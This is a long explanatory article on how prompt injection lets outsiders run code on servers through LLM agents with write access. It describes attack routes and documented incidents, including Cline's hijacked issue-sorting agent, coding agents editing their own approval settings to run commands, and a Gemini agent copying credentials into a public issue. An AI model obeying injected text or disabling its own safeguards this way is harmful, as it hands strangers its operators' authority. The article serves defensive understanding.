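# Remote code execution risk when a language model can write to servers and reads from external services

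## Background: agents, prompt injection and remote code execution

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what should follow, one small piece at a time. On its own, it can only reply with text. Companies now connect these models to other software so that the models can search a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file or restart a server. Some of the text a model then reads comes from strangers, and the model may act on it as if its user had written it. If the model can also change files or run commands on an organisation's servers, a stranger may be able to run code there without a password, which security engineers call remote code execution.

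### How an agent works

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out actions over several steps. A tool is any function the model can call, such as reading a web page, editing a file or running a command. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about the security of these systems since 2022, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, quoted in *Building effective agents* (Willison, 2024), use the word only for systems in which the model directs the process, and call a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the pattern in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes the most useful addition for security by requiring that an agent modify its environment. An agent that goes wrong may therefore change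 a server, rather than just produce bad text as a chatbot would.

The model acts on the server only through other code. In Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, a lesson for developers, the model returns a structured request, the developer's code runs the function, and the developer passes the result back to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide gives the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a request for the Paris temperature. Ordinary code fetches the figure, 25 degrees, and sends it back with the tool list, the original question and the model's request. The model then writes its sentence about the weather.

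An agent repeats that cycle until it finishes the job, and the text grows with every turn. Suppose an engineer asks one to find out why a company's website has slowed down. The text begins with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the engineer's question. The model calls a tool that reads the server's log, which is added to the text. It calls another that searches the web for an error message, which adds a forum page. Then it calls a tool that edits a configuration file. By then the text has at least four sets of authors: the developer, the engineer, the visitors whose requests left traces in the log, and whoever posted on the forum. The code that edits the file receives only a well-formed request, which looks the same whether the engineer's question or a sentence on the forum led to it. A session is one such run, in which the model works from a single continuous text.

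Developers try to separate text from different sources by using role tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single stream that these tags divide into the developer's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning and answers, and tool output. The tags also indicate priority. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

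### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Untrusted text is any content that an attacker could have written or altered. It includes web pages and incoming email, as well as less obvious sources such as bug reports from the public, third-party software documentation, and log entries that record what visitors typed.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves the instruction in something the model will read, without using the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a system that asks a model to score job applicants' CVs. One candidate hides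 a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve the application. If the model complies, the candidate has given an instruction to a system they have no access to.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a single sentence could derail GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. Given a text to translate, the model obeyed a command inside the text instead. It still did so after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain trick directions and that the model must ignore them. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection" and traced the flaw to the way developers combined untrusted text with their own instructions in a single string. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", and a Twitter user had used the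 phrase "prompt injection" the same month, but Willison's post popularized the term. Within days people were using the technique to get absurd and threatening replies from a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work.

Those examples were all direct injection, and many were jokes. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the attacker and the user need not be the same person. An attacker could put instructions on a public web page for a search to retrieve, email them to an assistant that reads the inbox, or plant them in a code repository that a code-completion model draws on. The researchers tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and found that text on a web page could steer the model even when human visitors could not see it. They also argued that once a model takes in outside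 text, processing that text is analogous to executing arbitrary code.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its own safety rules, usually to produce something its maker has forbidden. Willison (2024) defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model, and counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. The victims also tend to differ. A jailbreak that yields a recipe for napalm embarrasses the company that trained the model, whereas a prompt injection can harm the people using the model. In a 2025 newsletter, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison complained that developers who confuse the terms dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's embarrassment. Ye and colleagues, however, count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a higher-ranking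 role, such as the developer's.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a flaw that has affected websites for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor typed, such as a username, into the middle of an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and the database may then reveal or delete its records. Goodside's translation prompt had the same flaw because it pasted a stranger's words into an instruction.

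The two problems differ in how they can be fixed. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for that blank. The database takes instructions only from the command, so nothing in the visitor's text can become part of them, however it is worded.

In 2022, Willison hoped for a language model that would accept instructions and data through separate inputs. A reader, Niel Thiart, replied that one version of GPT-3 already did. That version turned out to be vulnerable too. Four days after proposing the name "prompt injection", Willison admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* to having "no idea how to reliably beat" the attack. By April 2023, Willison thought separating the inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language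 model architecture of the time.

David C's explanation is that a database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far. Developers can label a passage as data, but the model takes in the label as more tokens, and no separate mechanism enforces it. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The NCSC post calls the comparison dangerous because engineers who know web security tend to assume that the two flaws work alike. In a 2025 paper quoted in Willison's newsletter, Google security staff Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive also acknowledged that current models "do not provide rigorous separation between constituent parts of a prompt".

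Ye and colleagues tested whether role tags provide the missing boundary. They trained small classifiers, called role probes, on a model's internal activations. The training data was ordinary web text, with each passage wrapped in every tag in turn so that a probe could learn only the trace that a tag leaves inside the model. They then fed the model a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The figure was 83 percent with the tags removed and 85 percent with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. The probe's results therefore depended on the style of the passages and hardly at all on the tags.

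That case study used one fairly small open model, but the team found the same pattern in others. The measured confusion also correlated with successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2 percent where the probes registered the least confusion to 70 percent where they registered the most.

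Developers train models to disregard instructions in tool output, and some add automatic checks on what an agent does. These measures make injections less likely to succeed, sometimes much less likely, but they do not give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives. Willison reports a July 2026 test, commissioned by Anthropic from an outside firm, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with such a check. A few weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a way to bypass the check, though not by a classic injection.

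### Remote code execution

Remote code execution is an outsider's ability to run code of their choosing on someone else's computer, usually over the internet. The code runs with the permissions of the hijacked program. If that program could read the customer database, so can the intruder, who may then look for another flaw that gives full control of the machine, install something that survives a restart, or move on to neighbouring systems. Remote code execution therefore gives an attacker more options than many other flaws, which allow only one thing, such as leaking a file or crashing a service.

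Microsoft's *Security Update Severity Rating System* reserves its top grade, Critical, for flaws that could allow code execution without any action by the user, or in unavoidable everyday situations such as opening an email or visiting a web page. A flaw that exposes or corrupts users' data ranks one step lower, as Important. These grades describe the worst theoretical outcome, and Microsoft keeps a separate index for how likely anyone is to exploit a flaw.

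Microsoft's *Security bug bar sample*, a template for grading bugs, rates an anonymous outsider's ability to write arbitrarily to a server's file system as Critical, the same grade as arbitrary code execution. Servers run files, so someone who can alter a start-up script or a scheduled job only has to wait for the server to run the altered version. An agent with write access, meaning permission to change files, settings, data or running services, can therefore expose a server even if none of its tools runs commands directly.

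Attackers can get in through very ordinary software. Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, was in a widely used component that writes log messages. A crafted piece of text in a message could make a server fetch and run an attacker's code, and the flaw affected services from iCloud to Minecraft. Engineers could patch Log4Shell, but an attacker doesn't need a bug of that sort to exploit an agent that runs commands on a server. The agent's command tool may work exactly as designed, and the attacker still gets in if their text shapes the request. Greshake and colleagues suggested in 2023 that outside text behaves like code. They meant it as an analogy, but it becomes literal once the model's output goes to a command line.

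### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority has tricked it. For example, the caretaker of an apartment block has a master key, and residents leave repair requests in a lobby tray so that he can let himself into their flats to do the work. A stranger drops in a slip asking him to leave flat 12 unlocked. The caretaker uses his authority to open the flat, and the stranger, who has no such authority, gets in without stealing a key or forcing a lock.

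The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

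Nobody had broken in, and Hardy found it surprisingly hard to say which piece of software was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until the company gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for a given request.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file instead of just its name, and could have done so only if they already had permission to write to the file.

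Like Tymshare's compiler, an agent with server tools holds its operator's permissions while reading text from other people. David C prefers this comparison to the one with SQL, but notes that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". Tymshare's compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate pieces of code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's in the same stream. David C therefore advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed, and to take as the worst case whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

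## How outside text becomes a command on an internal server

David C advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed, so engineers need to know what a successful one could do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends tracing the path from low-trust text to an action with consequences, then finding the boundary that would limit the damage even if the model followed the injected text. An attack that ends with code running on a server requires four steps. An outsider gets text in front of the agent, the model treats it as an instruction, the model requests a tool, and the server carries out the request under the agent's identity.

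### From text to command

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that the agent comes across the attacker's content while doing legitimate work, so an outsider only needs a place to write that the agent will later read. That place can be a support form or a server log, though engineers think of logs as internal records. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which covers AI systems that investigate break-ins, notes that an intruder who suspects monitoring has a reason to give files names that look like instructions to an automated analyst.

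Researchers have already carried out such attacks on agents that run servers. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which crafted requests planted misleading entries in a system's telemetry (its logs and measurements). The agents that read these entries then compromised their own servers. A filter that relied on the known structure of telemetry blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. Filtering what reaches the model can therefore sometimes stop an attack at the start. A filter has less to check in a customer's complaint, which has no fixed structure.

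For the attack to work, the model has to act on the text it has read. Safety training helps less here than one might expect, because an attacker has to overcome a model's refusals only when the injected text asks for something the model would normally refuse, as Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. Restarting a service or editing a settings file is ordinary work for an operations agent. The attacker also doesn't need to know how the company's systems are arranged, since injected text can tell the model to inspect its tools and files and choose the next step from what it finds. Brodt and colleagues date the first explicit demonstration of this technique to August 2024.

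The model might ignore the injected text, or a separate detector might catch it, but both can fail some of the time, and attackers can often try again. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that five injected tasks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average when each was tried once, and 80 percent when each was tried 25 times. The model tested dated from October 2024 and newer ones resist much better, so these rates are out of date. Repetition still helps attackers wherever anyone can submit a ticket as often as they like.

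Once a model has accepted the instruction, it issues a tool call, provided the developer gave it a suitable tool. Ordinary code between the model and the tool can apply a fixed rule to the call, however persuasive the injected text was. A list of permitted tools helps, but whether a call is harmful often depends on its details. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a service should run. Changing the number to five is routine, but changing it to zero takes the service offline, so the rule has to check the number as well as the tool's name. The call looks the same whoever prompted it, so the rule has to forbid the action for everyone or use other information, such as a record of what the agent has read during the session.

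The server then receives a request with valid credentials and executes it under the agent's identity. OpenAI's guide warns that access to a system does not authorise every action possible there. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody gave it the job of signing contracts. A server that checks only credentials would likewise execute requests that fall outside the agent's assigned job.

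Tighter permissions on the agent's account can narrow that gap, as can a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact. Podala Narasimha also recommends credentials that carry both the requester's authority and the agent's, so that the server grants only what both are allowed to do. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. Using both sets of permissions works when a known employee makes the request, but less well when an automatic alert starts the job, because there is no requester whose permissions could set the limit.

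Podala Narasimha follows one attack through a design with several of these barriers, set in Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across a group of servers (a cluster). An outsider's log entry contains a request to reduce a payment service to zero copies. A model that can't change anything reads the log and passes a summary to a second model as quoted data. If the second model requests the change anyway, a gateway blocks it. If the gateway is misconfigured, the cluster's own control interface rejects the change. Podala Narasimha offers no measurements, so the walkthrough shows only how the design ought to behave. But it makes the suitably harsh assumption that "we grant the attacker the agent", meaning each barrier outside the agent has to hold even when the attacker chooses every tool call.

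### Three ways write access becomes code execution

How much an attacker gains depends on which tool they can get the agent to use. The simplest case is an agent that can run commands. CAISI gave its test agent a command line in an isolated Linux environment that stood in for a user's computer, and planted text with instructions to download and run a program from an untrusted address. The agent frequently did so. CAISI singled out this kind of task as both likely to succeed and highly consequential.

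Letting an agent edit files but not run commands is safer only if no other program acts on what the files contain. Programs do act on build scripts, start-up settings and dependency lists (the outside software a project needs). In another of OpenAI's examples, a code repository contains instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. If both changes go through, the build pipeline (the automated jobs that test, package and publish the software) may fetch and run the dependency without the test that could have caught it.

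That code may run hours later, on another machine and under the build pipeline's identity. The pipeline may be able to publish software to customers even if the agent can't. A sandbox around the agent doesn't restrict code that runs elsewhere.

An edit can also remove a restriction on a command tool the agent already has. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Text in a source file or bug report led the agent to change a settings file so that it could run commands without asking the user. It then ran a command the attacker had specified.

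Deployment and administration interfaces are a third route. They start and manage programs, so an agent that can use one to launch software an attacker chooses can execute code, even if its tool has a bland name such as "deploy". Podala Narasimha advises withholding several permissions from agents on a Kubernetes cluster, including permission to run commands inside a running program's container, read stored secrets, issue access tokens or change the permission rules. Each gives a direct path to greater privileges. For instance, an agent that can change the permission rules may be able to grant itself the others.

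Some write access doesn't allow code execution. An agent that can only restart a service runs the software already installed there, and one that can only add notes to a ticket changes text that no program executes. An attacker could still use either kind of access to cause an outage or falsify a record. To tell whether write access allows code execution, an engineer has to find out which programs read what the agent can change, and whether any of them runs it or treats it as instructions. This can be hard to work out in advance. At Tymshare, for example, nobody expected that a compiler's permission to save usage statistics would also cover the billing records.

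### External services as a way in and a way out

An external service is one that the organisation doesn't control or that accepts text from outsiders. External services can deliver instructions to an agent and receive data and results from it, and often one service does both. For example, if an agent reads and posts to a public bug tracker, an attacker can leave instructions there and collect the results from the agent's posts.

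An attacker can keep sending commands to an agent after the first injection, through a lasting channel that security engineers call command and control. Brodt and colleagues say that this requires the attacker's instructions to survive from one session to the next and the agent to fetch untrusted text from the internet. An October 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT met both conditions. Instructions planted in the chatbot's long-term memory directed it to keep fetching new commands from a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Whoever controlled the page could then change the commands without another injection.

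Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request can send stolen information out. Loading an image is enough, and so is showing the user a link to click. Seeing a command's output also helps an attacker plan the next command, which they would otherwise have to do by guesswork.

Cutting an agent off from the internet gives only partial protection. The agent can still read text by outsiders in tickets and logs stored inside the company, and an attacker doesn't need an outgoing connection to delete a database or slip a change into published software. Isolation does help once code is running. In Podala Narasimha's design, a malicious script in a sandbox with no outside connection can't download more code or send anything back. The agent itself usually keeps at least one outside connection, because it has to reach the model, which often runs on a provider's machines.

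### Why the risks compound

When an agent reads untrusted text, more people can steer it, and write access lets them do more serious harm with it. In the table below, an agent "can write to servers" if it has any of the three routes to code execution.

| Reads untrusted text? | Can write to servers? | Worst outcome | Who can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Wrong answers, or private information shown to an employee who should not see it | The agent's own users, or a model error |
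| Yes | No | Theft of anything the agent can read, if it also has a way to send data out; otherwise misleading answers | Anyone who can write text that the agent reads |
| No | Yes | Damage to servers, or harmful code running on them | Employees who may give the agent instructions, or a model error |
| Yes | Yes | Code of an outsider's choosing running on servers | Anyone who can write text that the agent reads |

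An agent that can write to servers is dangerous even if it reads only trusted text. Podala Narasimha's threat model includes a junior employee who uses the agent to do things that their own account does not allow. It also includes failures with no attacker, such as an agent that keeps restarting a service when the fault lies in a database the service depends on. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary. An organisation knows who its employees are and can look up what they asked for, but once the agent also reads text from outsiders, people the organisation doesn't know can use the same powers.

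Chu observes that attacks on agents do harm by combining authorised actions, each of which may be harmless alone. A review that approves tools one at a time will miss this. For example, the support team may have a good reason to connect the agent to its tickets, and the infrastructure team may have a good reason to let it edit configuration files, but neither team has approved the combination.

It is difficult to keep outsiders' text away from an operations agent because much of its job is reading. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run networks and IT systems, says these agents depend on material that includes tickets, written procedures, on-call notes, reports on past incidents and chat transcripts. It therefore treats prompt injection as a central design problem, and warns that tests using only clean, authoritative descriptions of incidents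 will probably overstate how much an agent can safely do alone. Connecting an agent with server access to a log viewer can move it from the third row of the table to the fourth, even though its write permissions stay the same.

### An operations assistant, one permission at a time

Imagine a company that sells appointment software to 9,000 dental practices. Six engineers look after its servers, and anyone on the internet can fill in its support form. The company sets up an assistant for the engineers and gradually gives it more to do. At each stage, the company should ask who can run code on its servers.

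At first, the assistant only answers questions, using the company's written procedures, which only the six engineers can edit. It has no tools that change anything. The engineers can already run code on the servers through their own accounts, and the assistant doesn't give anyone else a way to do so.

The company then lets the model read support tickets so that it can summarise the night's complaints each morning. Strangers can now write text that the model will read, but they can't run code through it. A hostile ticket could distort the summary and send an engineer looking for a fault that doesn't exist. It might even lead the engineer to make a harmful change, but the model couldn't make that change itself.

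A restart resolves many of the overnight complaints, so the company gives the assistant permission to restart servers. Anyone with a web browser can now interrupt the service for thousands of dentists if an injection works. They still can't run their own code, because a restart loads only the software that the engineers installed.

Someone then suggests letting the assistant reconfigure the servers too, so that it could fix many faults permanently. The risk now depends on what the company's tool lets the assistant change. If the tool accepts only a memory limit between two fixed values, a hostile ticket can do little more than slow the servers down. But if the tool can edit the whole configuration file, and some settings decide which programs the server launches when it starts, anyone who can submit a ticket may be able to run code on the servers. The assistant's permission to restart the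 servers, which could previously only cause an outage, would also let the attacker apply the new setting immediately.

Finally, the company adds web search so the assistant can look up error messages. Anyone whose page turns up in those searches can now also feed text to the assistant, and the assistant gains another way to send data out. If the assistant uses one account for every server, an attacker's code can reach all of them.

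Nobody in this story decided to let the public run code on the servers, and no single request would have looked like a proposal to do that. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule would have exposed the problem at the restart stage, because a customer has no right to restart the servers, so the assistant should not have that right while it reads a customer's ticket. In its simplest form, the rule would also prevent the overnight repairs that made the assistant worth having.

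### The lethal trifecta

The best-known warning about combining permissions in an agent is the "lethal trifecta", which Willison described in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send that data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent send them the private data. If any one is missing, the theft fails because the agent has no private data to steal, never receives the attacker's instruction, or cannot send the data out.

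A single tool can combine all three. Willison cites a connector that let agents use GitHub. It could read public bug reports that an attacker might have filed, read a user's private code, and expose that code by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Willison lists similar data-stealing flaws in more than a dozen products since April 2023, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

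That repair works because the trifecta describes data theft, and stolen data has to leave the system. It does much less against code execution. Suppose the operations assistant can edit the whole configuration file but can't see any private data. An attacker can still use a hostile ticket to make it change a setting so that the server runs the attacker's code. The same is true if the assistant can read private data but can't send anything out. Each version lacks one element of the trifecta, but an outsider may still be able to run code, because the attack needs only untrusted text and the right kind of write access.

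Willison (2025) acknowledged in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, that the trifecta covers only data theft and leaves out "even nastier risks". He welcomed Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* for adding the ability to change state to the list of dangerous properties. An update to the same post adds that untrusted input and the ability to change state can cause harm together even without private data. Other lists of risks also treat data theft and code execution separately. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives "Unexpected Code Execution" its own entry in its top ten for agents, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. CAISI lists stealing a user's data and running malicious code as separate examples of what a hijacked agent might do.

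Data theft came to dominate the discussion partly because it is more common in the public record. Of the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues tabulated from February 2023 to January 2026, more than half ended in data theft of some kind, and five in remote code execution. The table covers prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so it is weak evidence of how often criminals do either. Brodt and colleagues still rank code execution as the most severe outcome, partly because it can begin a conventional intrusion that no longer depends on the model.

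Code running on a server can also do things the assistant cannot. An assistant with no access to customer records may be able to reconfigure the machine that stores them. A program launched there could read the records if the server's permissions allow it, and open its own outside connection if the network allows it. Someone checking the assistant's tools against the trifecta would find no access to private data and no means of external communication, and might reasonably conclude that the records were safe.

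## Documented cases, from demonstrations to the Cline incident

For seven weeks, a real company ran an agent with much the same combination of permissions as the one at the invented dental software company. Cline makes an open-source coding agent that developers install in their editors or run from a command line, and by early 2026 it was celebrating five million installations. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish a version of the command-line program that Cline had not approved. Two accounts cover the incident in detail: Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and *Clinejection* (2026), by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who had found the weakness and warned the company about it.

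### How an issue-sorting agent could reach Cline's releases

Cline develops its software on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a public bug report or request. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added an automated job that ran Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue, to read it, look through the code and post a first response. The job pasted the issue's title directly into the model's prompt and gave the model tools for editing files, searching the web and running commands. Any GitHub user could trigger it.

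Cline had restricted the job to a temporary machine and given it GitHub credentials that let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. According to Khan, the only secret the job could access directly was the key for Cline's Anthropic account. An engineer reviewing those permissions could reasonably have concluded that a hostile issue could do little more than run up a bill.

The permissions did not contain the agent, because its job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's software. GitHub lets a project cache copies of outside software so that build jobs can reuse them. Any job running on a project's main branch can read and add to this cache, even if the job has no need for it. Cline's issue-sorting job ran on the main branch, as did a nightly job that published a test version of Cline and took its dependencies from the cache. Code running in the sorting job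 could push the genuine copies out of the cache and leave altered ones in their place. The next nightly job would then load the altered copies and run the attacker's code on a machine that held the credentials for publishing Cline.

A recent change at GitHub had made this much easier. A job can't overwrite a cache entry, and Cline's sorting job had no permission to delete one, so an attacker had to overfill the cache and wait for GitHub to delete old entries. GitHub used to do that once a day, but from 20 November 2025 it did so immediately, which cut the wait to minutes. Cline added its agent a month later.

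Cline's credentials for publishing its nightly test version were as useful to a thief as those for its main release, when they should have been less useful. The two marketplaces that distribute its extension for the VS Code editor tie credentials to the publisher, so a credential that can publish the test version can also publish the main release. On npm, the public registry from which developers download JavaScript software, Cline released its nightly and regular command-line versions as a single package. As at Tymshare, each of these arrangements had an ordinary reason.

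Khan tested the injection only on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic account. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran his code in every attempt.

### The ignored report and the surviving token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel for security reports, and emailed Cline's security address the same day. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January, after another researcher had raised the matter in the company's chat forum, and sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January. He emailed a last time on 7 February and received a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within thirty minutes.

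Cline then replaced its publishing credentials for the VS Code marketplaces, but on npm it deleted the wrong token (a secret string that works like a password for software), and the exposed one stayed active. Cline checked its work on a management page, but that page didn't display the exposed token, so it listed no active tokens.

The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the marketplaces. He passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced all the credentials and that the old tokens no longer worked. Cline also said it had audited every release since December and found nothing wrong, which was true at the time.

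At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0. The security firm StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release fourteen minutes later, based on the detection time given by Likhith (2026), writing for the firm. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the right token, so the bad release was available for about eight hours. Likhith reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

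The only change from the previous release was that installing Cline also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source personal assistant. Cline points out that OpenClaw is legitimate software and describes the effect on users as low. But the intruder could have used the same token to release any code to Cline's users, whose computers tend to hold source code and credentials for other systems.

It is also odd to call OpenClaw harmless, because it is itself a powerful agent. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an examination of its code by a team at IBM Research that same month. OpenClaw can run commands on the computer that hosts it, typically with all the privileges of the person who installed it, and by default its main session has no sandbox. Installing OpenClaw is not the same as running it, and Cline found no sign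 that anyone had lost data, but several thousand downloads had included this second agent without the recipients asking for it.

Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent, stopped its release jobs from using the cache and given up long-lived npm tokens. In its post-mortem, Cline concludes that letting a model with a command line read untrusted input in a build pipeline is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", the ability to type commands on the machine. This is true only if the model always does what strangers ask, as it did in Khan's tests.

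### What nobody has established about the intruder

Security vendor Snyk's article *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had described. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, says only that someone "reportedly" did, which fits the evidence better.

After finding the flaw, Khan kept checking Cline's public job records for signs that someone was exploiting it. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that he recognised as a likely sign of a tampered cache, and he infers that someone had poisoned it. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the person used it. There are other ways into a build pipeline, such as a hostile code contribution or a maintainer's hijacked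 account. Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done through the agent and confirms that an outsider used the token, but does not explain how the outsider got it. Neither account identifies a hostile issue that the agent read.

It is also unclear how many people were involved. One person may have tampered with the cache, written the anonymous email and published the release, or another researcher may have tampered with the cache. Khan presumes that the publisher exploited the same flaw. Whoever tampered with the cache did not learn of the weakness from Khan's article, because the failures began nine days before he published it. They could have learned of it from the security firm Aikido, which had described the same mistake in other companies' pipelines in December.

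The exposed design, the use of the token and the unauthorised release are therefore certain, while the prompt injection is a good inference. If that inference is correct, a stranger used a bug report to manipulate an agent, which led to software running on other people's computers.

### Coding agents on developers' machines

Cline's mistake was common, and researchers had been publishing similar flaws for months. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger released a report nearly every day on weaknesses in AI tools, most of them coding agents. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarised the first fifteen reports, which covered products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and several smaller companies. All of the attacks began with injected text, and some led to stolen data and many to code execution.

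The GitHub Copilot flaw mentioned earlier (CVE-2025-53773) was one of these. It let the agent edit the settings file that made it ask before running commands. Rehberger found the same weakness in Amp, another coding agent, which could edit its settings to approve new commands or connect new tools. Amp's makers fixed the flaw.

Other products could be attacked without that extra step. Rehberger spent $500 testing Devin, an agent that works through programming tasks unattended, and found that it had no protection against injected commands. One of its tools could also open the agent's machine to connections from the internet. OpenHands, a similar open-source agent, downloaded and launched a program that posed as a support tool, which let the attacker control the machine remotely. In October 2024, Rehberger had used the same approach on a version of Claude that operates a computer. Google's Jules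 had an unrestricted outgoing connection, so an attacker could control it remotely as well.

OpenAI's Codex restricted which sites the agent could contact, but the approved list included a cloud provider's domain, under which anyone can rent a server.

Some vendors fixed the flaws, but in what Willison considers an alarming number of cases, the vendor had not done so within the 90 or 120 days that Rehberger allowed before publishing. Willison guesses that fixing most of the remaining flaws would have removed much of what made the products useful. For example, an agent built to install and run software can't easily refuse to do so.

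One skilled person ran these demonstrations against mid-2025 products, many of which have changed since. The demonstrations show that the route existed in each product, but they give little indication of how often an ordinary attacker would have succeeded.

### Agents in build pipelines

A hijacked agent on a laptop endangers one developer and whatever that developer can reach, but an agent in a build pipeline may run alongside credentials that could be used to reach every user of the software. Aikido studied pipelines in which companies had connected agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to incoming issues and proposed code changes. Daelman reported in *PromptPwnd* in December 2025 that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the weakness, though Aikido had confirmed a working attack for only some of the pipelines it found.

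The example Daelman describes in full is Google's use of Gemini to sort issues on the public repository for Gemini CLI. The agent's commands only let it print text and view, edit and comment on issues. But it also held keys for Gemini and Google Cloud, and a GitHub token that could write to the project's issues and proposed changes. Aikido made a private copy of the repository, put test credentials in it and submitted an issue with hidden instructions. The agent copied the credentials into the text of the issue, which anyone could have read on a public project. Google fixed the problem within four days of hearing about it.

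Aikido did not run code of its choosing in that attack, and didn't need to, because someone who holds a project's credentials can often use them from their own computer. Although the agent could run only a few harmless-looking commands, it had the whole lethal trifecta.

Daelman also notes that Claude Code and Codex, when used this way, start by default only for people who already have permission to change the project. Developers can switch that protection off, as Cline did that same month. Daelman calls doing so with Claude Code extremely dangerous.

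Aikido sells a product that scans for this weakness, so its statements about how widespread the problem is warrant some care, but later findings support them. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) covers research presented at the Black Hat security conference on agents that the three companies were running in their own GitHub repositories. At Anthropic, an injection in an issue led to remote code execution, and then to reading arbitrary files and stealing credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's own service. Anthropic issued several patches while the researchers were still reporting to it, and eventually registered the flaw as CVE-2026-54316.

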